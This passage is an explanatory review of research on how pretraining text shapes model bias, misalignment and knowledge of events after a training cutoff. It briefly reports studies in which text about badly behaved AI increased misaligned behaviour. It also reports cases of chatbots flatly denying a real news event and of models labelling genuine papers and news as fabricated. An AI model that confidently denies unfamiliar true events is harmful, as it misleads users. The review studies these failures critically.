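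It is less certain that the results apply to larger models. Across several debiasing methods, changes in the BabyLM's bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 with changes in BERT's. That figure overstates the match, because it comes from a handful of methods and a technique that weights the two measures to maximize the correlation. BERT is also old and small, so the experiments don't show that the same changes would work on a model that generates long answers after training on trillions of tokens. They also don't show that preferring fewer stereotyped sentences leads to fairer treatment of users, since earlier studies found only a weak link between such tests and bias in real tasks. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, then checking them on larger models.

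### Larger models trained on different text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying how much of the pretraining text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding more synthetic documents about badly behaved AI increased misaligned behavior, and adding more about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. This is stronger evidence than cross-tuning provides that pretraining text can create a lasting tendency, although it concerns how models behave as AI systems, not a human cognitive bias.

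Removing bad text from the training data can also make a model's bad behavior harder to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress by adjusting their internal activations during generation. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text were less toxic after this adjustment.

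Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text fixed, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. Some of the difference could come from the extra training. Their result is compatible with the BabyLM one, which measured bias with no later attempt to suppress toxicity. A developer who plans to release a base model has more reason to filter the training data than one who will control the model's output afterwards.

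### Choosing a remedy

Filtering works best when the unwanted material is confined to a few documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats kept knowledge of the subject out of models even when people later tried to undo the safeguard. Filtering out toxic text had not given such lasting protection in other studies. The paper suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which filtering can remove. Common misconceptions and stereotypes are spread across many more documents, which makes them poor targets for filtering.

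Rebalancing can work on widespread biases and keeps more of the text. For the false belief repeated in 90 documents out of 100, a developer could make the truth equally common either by repeating the 10 true documents or by deleting 80 of the false ones. Repetition adds to the cost of training, while deletion loses everything else in those 80 documents. Either way, someone has to know which documents are false. Swapping gendered words avoids this problem because it requires only a list of words, but no such list exists for loss aversion or the certainty effect.

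Post-training takes far less compute than changing a large model's pretraining text, which requires training the model again. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on just 60 biased questions, each paired with many different valid answers. Across all 4,442 questions, deep biases fell from 10.8% to 6.3% and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%, with almost no loss on other benchmarks. Fine-tuning therefore removed about 40% of each kind, although Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove because they fell by fewer percentage points. The results from changing the prompt support this conclusion better, since those changes removed 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones.

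Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a pretraining bias in place if the new data don't contradict it. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic questions about familiar things. They then tested it on questions of the same form that contradicted common sense or used nonsense words. Guessing would score 50% on these questions.

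| Fine-tuning data | Familiar | Contradicts common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Names replaced by random letters | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

In the second row, another language model replaced the things and events in every question with random letters, both in training and in testing, so the model had to rely on the logic. With only 100 training examples, this lowered accuracy on familiar questions from 99.5% to 87.5%, but raised accuracy on questions that contradicted common sense from 70.8% to 82.5%. The method suits only problems in which the names don't matter.

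Names and group membership are sometimes relevant to questions about people. A person's sex can matter to a diagnosis, for example, but shouldn't affect a job reference. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) finds that standard reinforcement learning after pretraining perpetuates bias, and proposes giving equal average rewards to responses to two prompts that differ only in demographic details. This first required labeling about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether those details should affect the answer.

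## Text and events dated after the training data

A corpus can't include reports of an event that happened after the corpus was collected. Outsiders can therefore use dates to establish that something is new to a model without seeing its training data.

The guarantee depends on knowing when the data end, and stated cutoffs are only a rough guide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their answers got worse. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's scores fell in February 2023 and again in December 2024. Grok-4 reported its cutoff as November 2023, although it did well on events up to late 2024. Depending on the model, between 13% and 99% of questions about events after its last drop went unanswered, even though the prompt told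 models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

### A model two years out of date

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) made the first large measurement of how well models predict text written after their training data. They trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters. One model in each pair learned only from text up to September 2017, and the other from the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted other articles from 2018 and 2019. The table gives their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

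| Text | Model with recent data | Outdated model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (smaller collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The outdated models fell further behind as the articles got newer. Their predictions worsened most on names and numbers, and worsened faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. A model with about 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall but fell behind at the same rate. Sixty percent is a small increase by later standards, so this result doesn't show how a model thousands of times larger would perform.

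Lazaridou and colleagues also looked at 287 words that were absent from the older text or much rarer in it, such as "Novichok". The first time one of these words appeared in an article, the outdated model's perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the model's context and 2,719 if it wasn't. The model could use a new word almost immediately, but only by copying it from the context.

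### Training a model on each year of the web

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three filtered web corpora, with crawls starting in 2013 and ending between 2022 and 2025. Over that time, documents became longer and easier to compress, and their topics and grammar moved further from those of 2013 almost every year.

Some of this drift came from changes in the crawler. The sharpest change was in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of different sites in each corpus doubled or tripled. Text generated by language models may have added to the drift after 2022, but most of the trends began long before.

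To find out whether the drift matters to a model, the team pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each corpus. Let L(s, t) be the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Suppose the 2015 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020, and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.00 on the same text. The 2015 model's excess loss is the difference, 0.10. We subtract the 2020 model's loss because some years' text is harder for every model to predict, even one trained on that year.

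Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It grew faster when the training text was the older of the two. A likely reason is that pages from 2020 still discuss the events of 2015, but not the reverse. The faster growth applies in practice, because people use a model after its training data was collected.

These models were small, and each was trained on text from a single year, whereas commercial models are trained on text from many years. The excess loss may therefore differ in size for commercial models, but in these models text did not become unfamiliar abruptly at any date.

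### Newer test items are not always harder

Thomas and colleagues then tested two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with web access and thinking turned off. They grouped the test items by year. Both models did worse on later items in SCIDOCA, which asks which paper a hidden citation refers to, and better on later items in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles.

The articles in StreamingQA end in 2020, almost certainly well before these models' training data do, so the improvement isn't evidence of how the models handle text after the cutoff. The improvement may come from the web having more text about recent years. The decline on SCIDOCA is also ambiguous, because the model has to choose among all the papers that the source paper cites. The task would get harder if reference lists grew longer, even if the subject was familiar. Excess loss avoids this problem because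 it compares two models on the same text.

Whether scores rose or fell, the most recent one best predicted the next. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predictions of a year's score were less accurate when they relied on older scores. Using only the previous year's score instead of the average of all earlier years cut the average error by about a third. This is useful for choosing a model, but it works because performance usually changes gradually, so last year's score can't be used to anticipate a sudden event.

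### Old facts in different years of text

Even facts that never change can be more prominent in one year's text than another's. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, studied this with eight "point-in-time" models. All had the same design and 4 billion parameters, but each was trained on pages crawled in a different year, between 2017 and 2024. Each year's data also include much older pages, because the crawl year is when a page was collected.

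For each of 16,239 multiple-choice questions, the team measured each model's loss on the question together with its right answer, then calculated

variability = standard deviation of the eight losses / their mean

The advice to rinse soap off dishes with water had low variability. The fact that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits a planet's surface had high variability, although it was true in every year.

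Su and colleagues then followed six other models through pretraining. The earliest available versions scored about the same on both groups of questions. By the end of training, the models scored 7.3 points higher on the high-variability group, even though the web covers those facts less evenly. On this scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. The gap shrank to 1.4 points after the team controlled for difficulty, and it was positive in only 22 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Variation between years is therefore a poor sign that a model trained on many years of text will struggle with a fact.

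### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

A model could do well on next year's text overall and still be wrong about the year's biggest story, because a single improbable event can have almost no effect on average measures of drift. In Lazaridou's smaller news collection, new words made up about 0.7% of the test text. The outdated model predicted these words far worse than the rest, but excluding them would have lowered its perplexity by only about 1%.

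On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, *WIRED* asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, rejected the premise of the question and suggested the user had probably seen misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

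*WIRED* called such answers expected behavior, because the training data for its version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The claim was also unlikely beforehand, since countries rarely capture each other's presidents. But neither fact justifies a flat denial. Data ending in September 2024 can't show that something didn't happen in January 2026, and the answers could have included that caveat.

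CJR rejects the cutoff as an explanation. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the earlier error to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity gave a similar explanation for its own error. Its spokesperson told *WIRED* that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", which CJR says led the system to use less computing power on it.

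The second test doesn't prove that the decisions were inconsistent, because OpenAI could have changed how ChatGPT handled the question in the meantime. Marcus noticed that the problem seemed to be fixed within a couple of hours, and he suspected a manual correction. Either way, the underlying model had no information about the raid, and the correct answer came from the search.

This case shows that a chatbot with access to search can deny a major event that news outlets have already reported, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The case involved one event in its first few hours, and a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to become a news story. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose many events by a fixed rule, ask about each one several times, and count both correct and incorrect answers.

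### What search can and cannot fix

As with rare facts, search lets a model read the answer instead of recalling it. Lazaridou and colleagues found early evidence that outdated training data does little harm to a model's ability to answer questions about a text it is given. When they gave models news articles from 2009 and questions about them, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

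The system still has to run a search, find a good source and use it over what the model learned in training. The first step is especially likely to fail for surprising news, because a model that assigns high probability to its outdated answer is less likely to search for a new one.

A failed search can also mislead a model. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests whether models can identify made-up references to scientific papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the main test. With access to three databases, it caught more of the fakes but wrongly flagged 47.8% of the real papers. It tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no match, although each database is missing many real papers. Databases also lag on recent papers, so this habit is likely to be most harmful for new ones.

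### Real items that look made up

The same study gives some of the best evidence on how models judge things that are true but unfamiliar. Most of the real papers in the main test dated from 2021 to 2023. On real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate without lookups rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 12% and 7%, but they had the latest cutoffs of the models tested, so they may have seen some of these papers in training. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced false alarms, but mostly by making them decline to judge.

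Models make similar errors with news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave four recent models passages from after their training cutoffs and asked whether each was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The error rate on genuine passages ranged from 20% to 68% across the models. They could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent, because when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. Another language model had written the fabrications, so its style may have made them easier to identify.

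Whether the models questioned an article also depended on the task. When three of the four models made forecasts from the same fabricated articles, their explanations questioned the invented event only 4–6% of the time. A model can therefore question real news when asked to look for fakes, yet rely on fake news in other tasks. Search access makes the second error more likely because it can return false reports along with true ones.

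Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had GPT-4o-mini role-play US adults and rate the believability of claims about events after its cutoff on a scale from 1 to 7. True claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25. The team then gave the model a description of common persuasion tactics and a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. The average rose to 4.69 for true claims and fell to 2.63 for false ones.

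When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the briefing without the reminder, belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while belief in false claims did not fall. A language model wrote all the false claims, so the gains may not apply to falsehoods that people write.

Sometimes the right answer is that a claim can't be verified yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 4,392 claims about events in November 2025, with evidence cut off three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. With only the earliest evidence, capable models often correctly labeled claims as unverifiable. However, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims at that stage, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 84%.

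None of these four studies varied how surprising the true items were, so their results can't show whether models distrust claims for being new or for being improbable. A direct test could use prediction-market odds from before each event to choose equally recent true outcomes, some that had seemed likely and some that had seemed unlikely. It would also need false claims that had seemed just as unlikely. Without search, a model has no sound basis for telling the unlikely truths from these false claims, so its best answer is "I don't know." With search, the test would show whether the model looks for evidence and changes its answer when it finds some.
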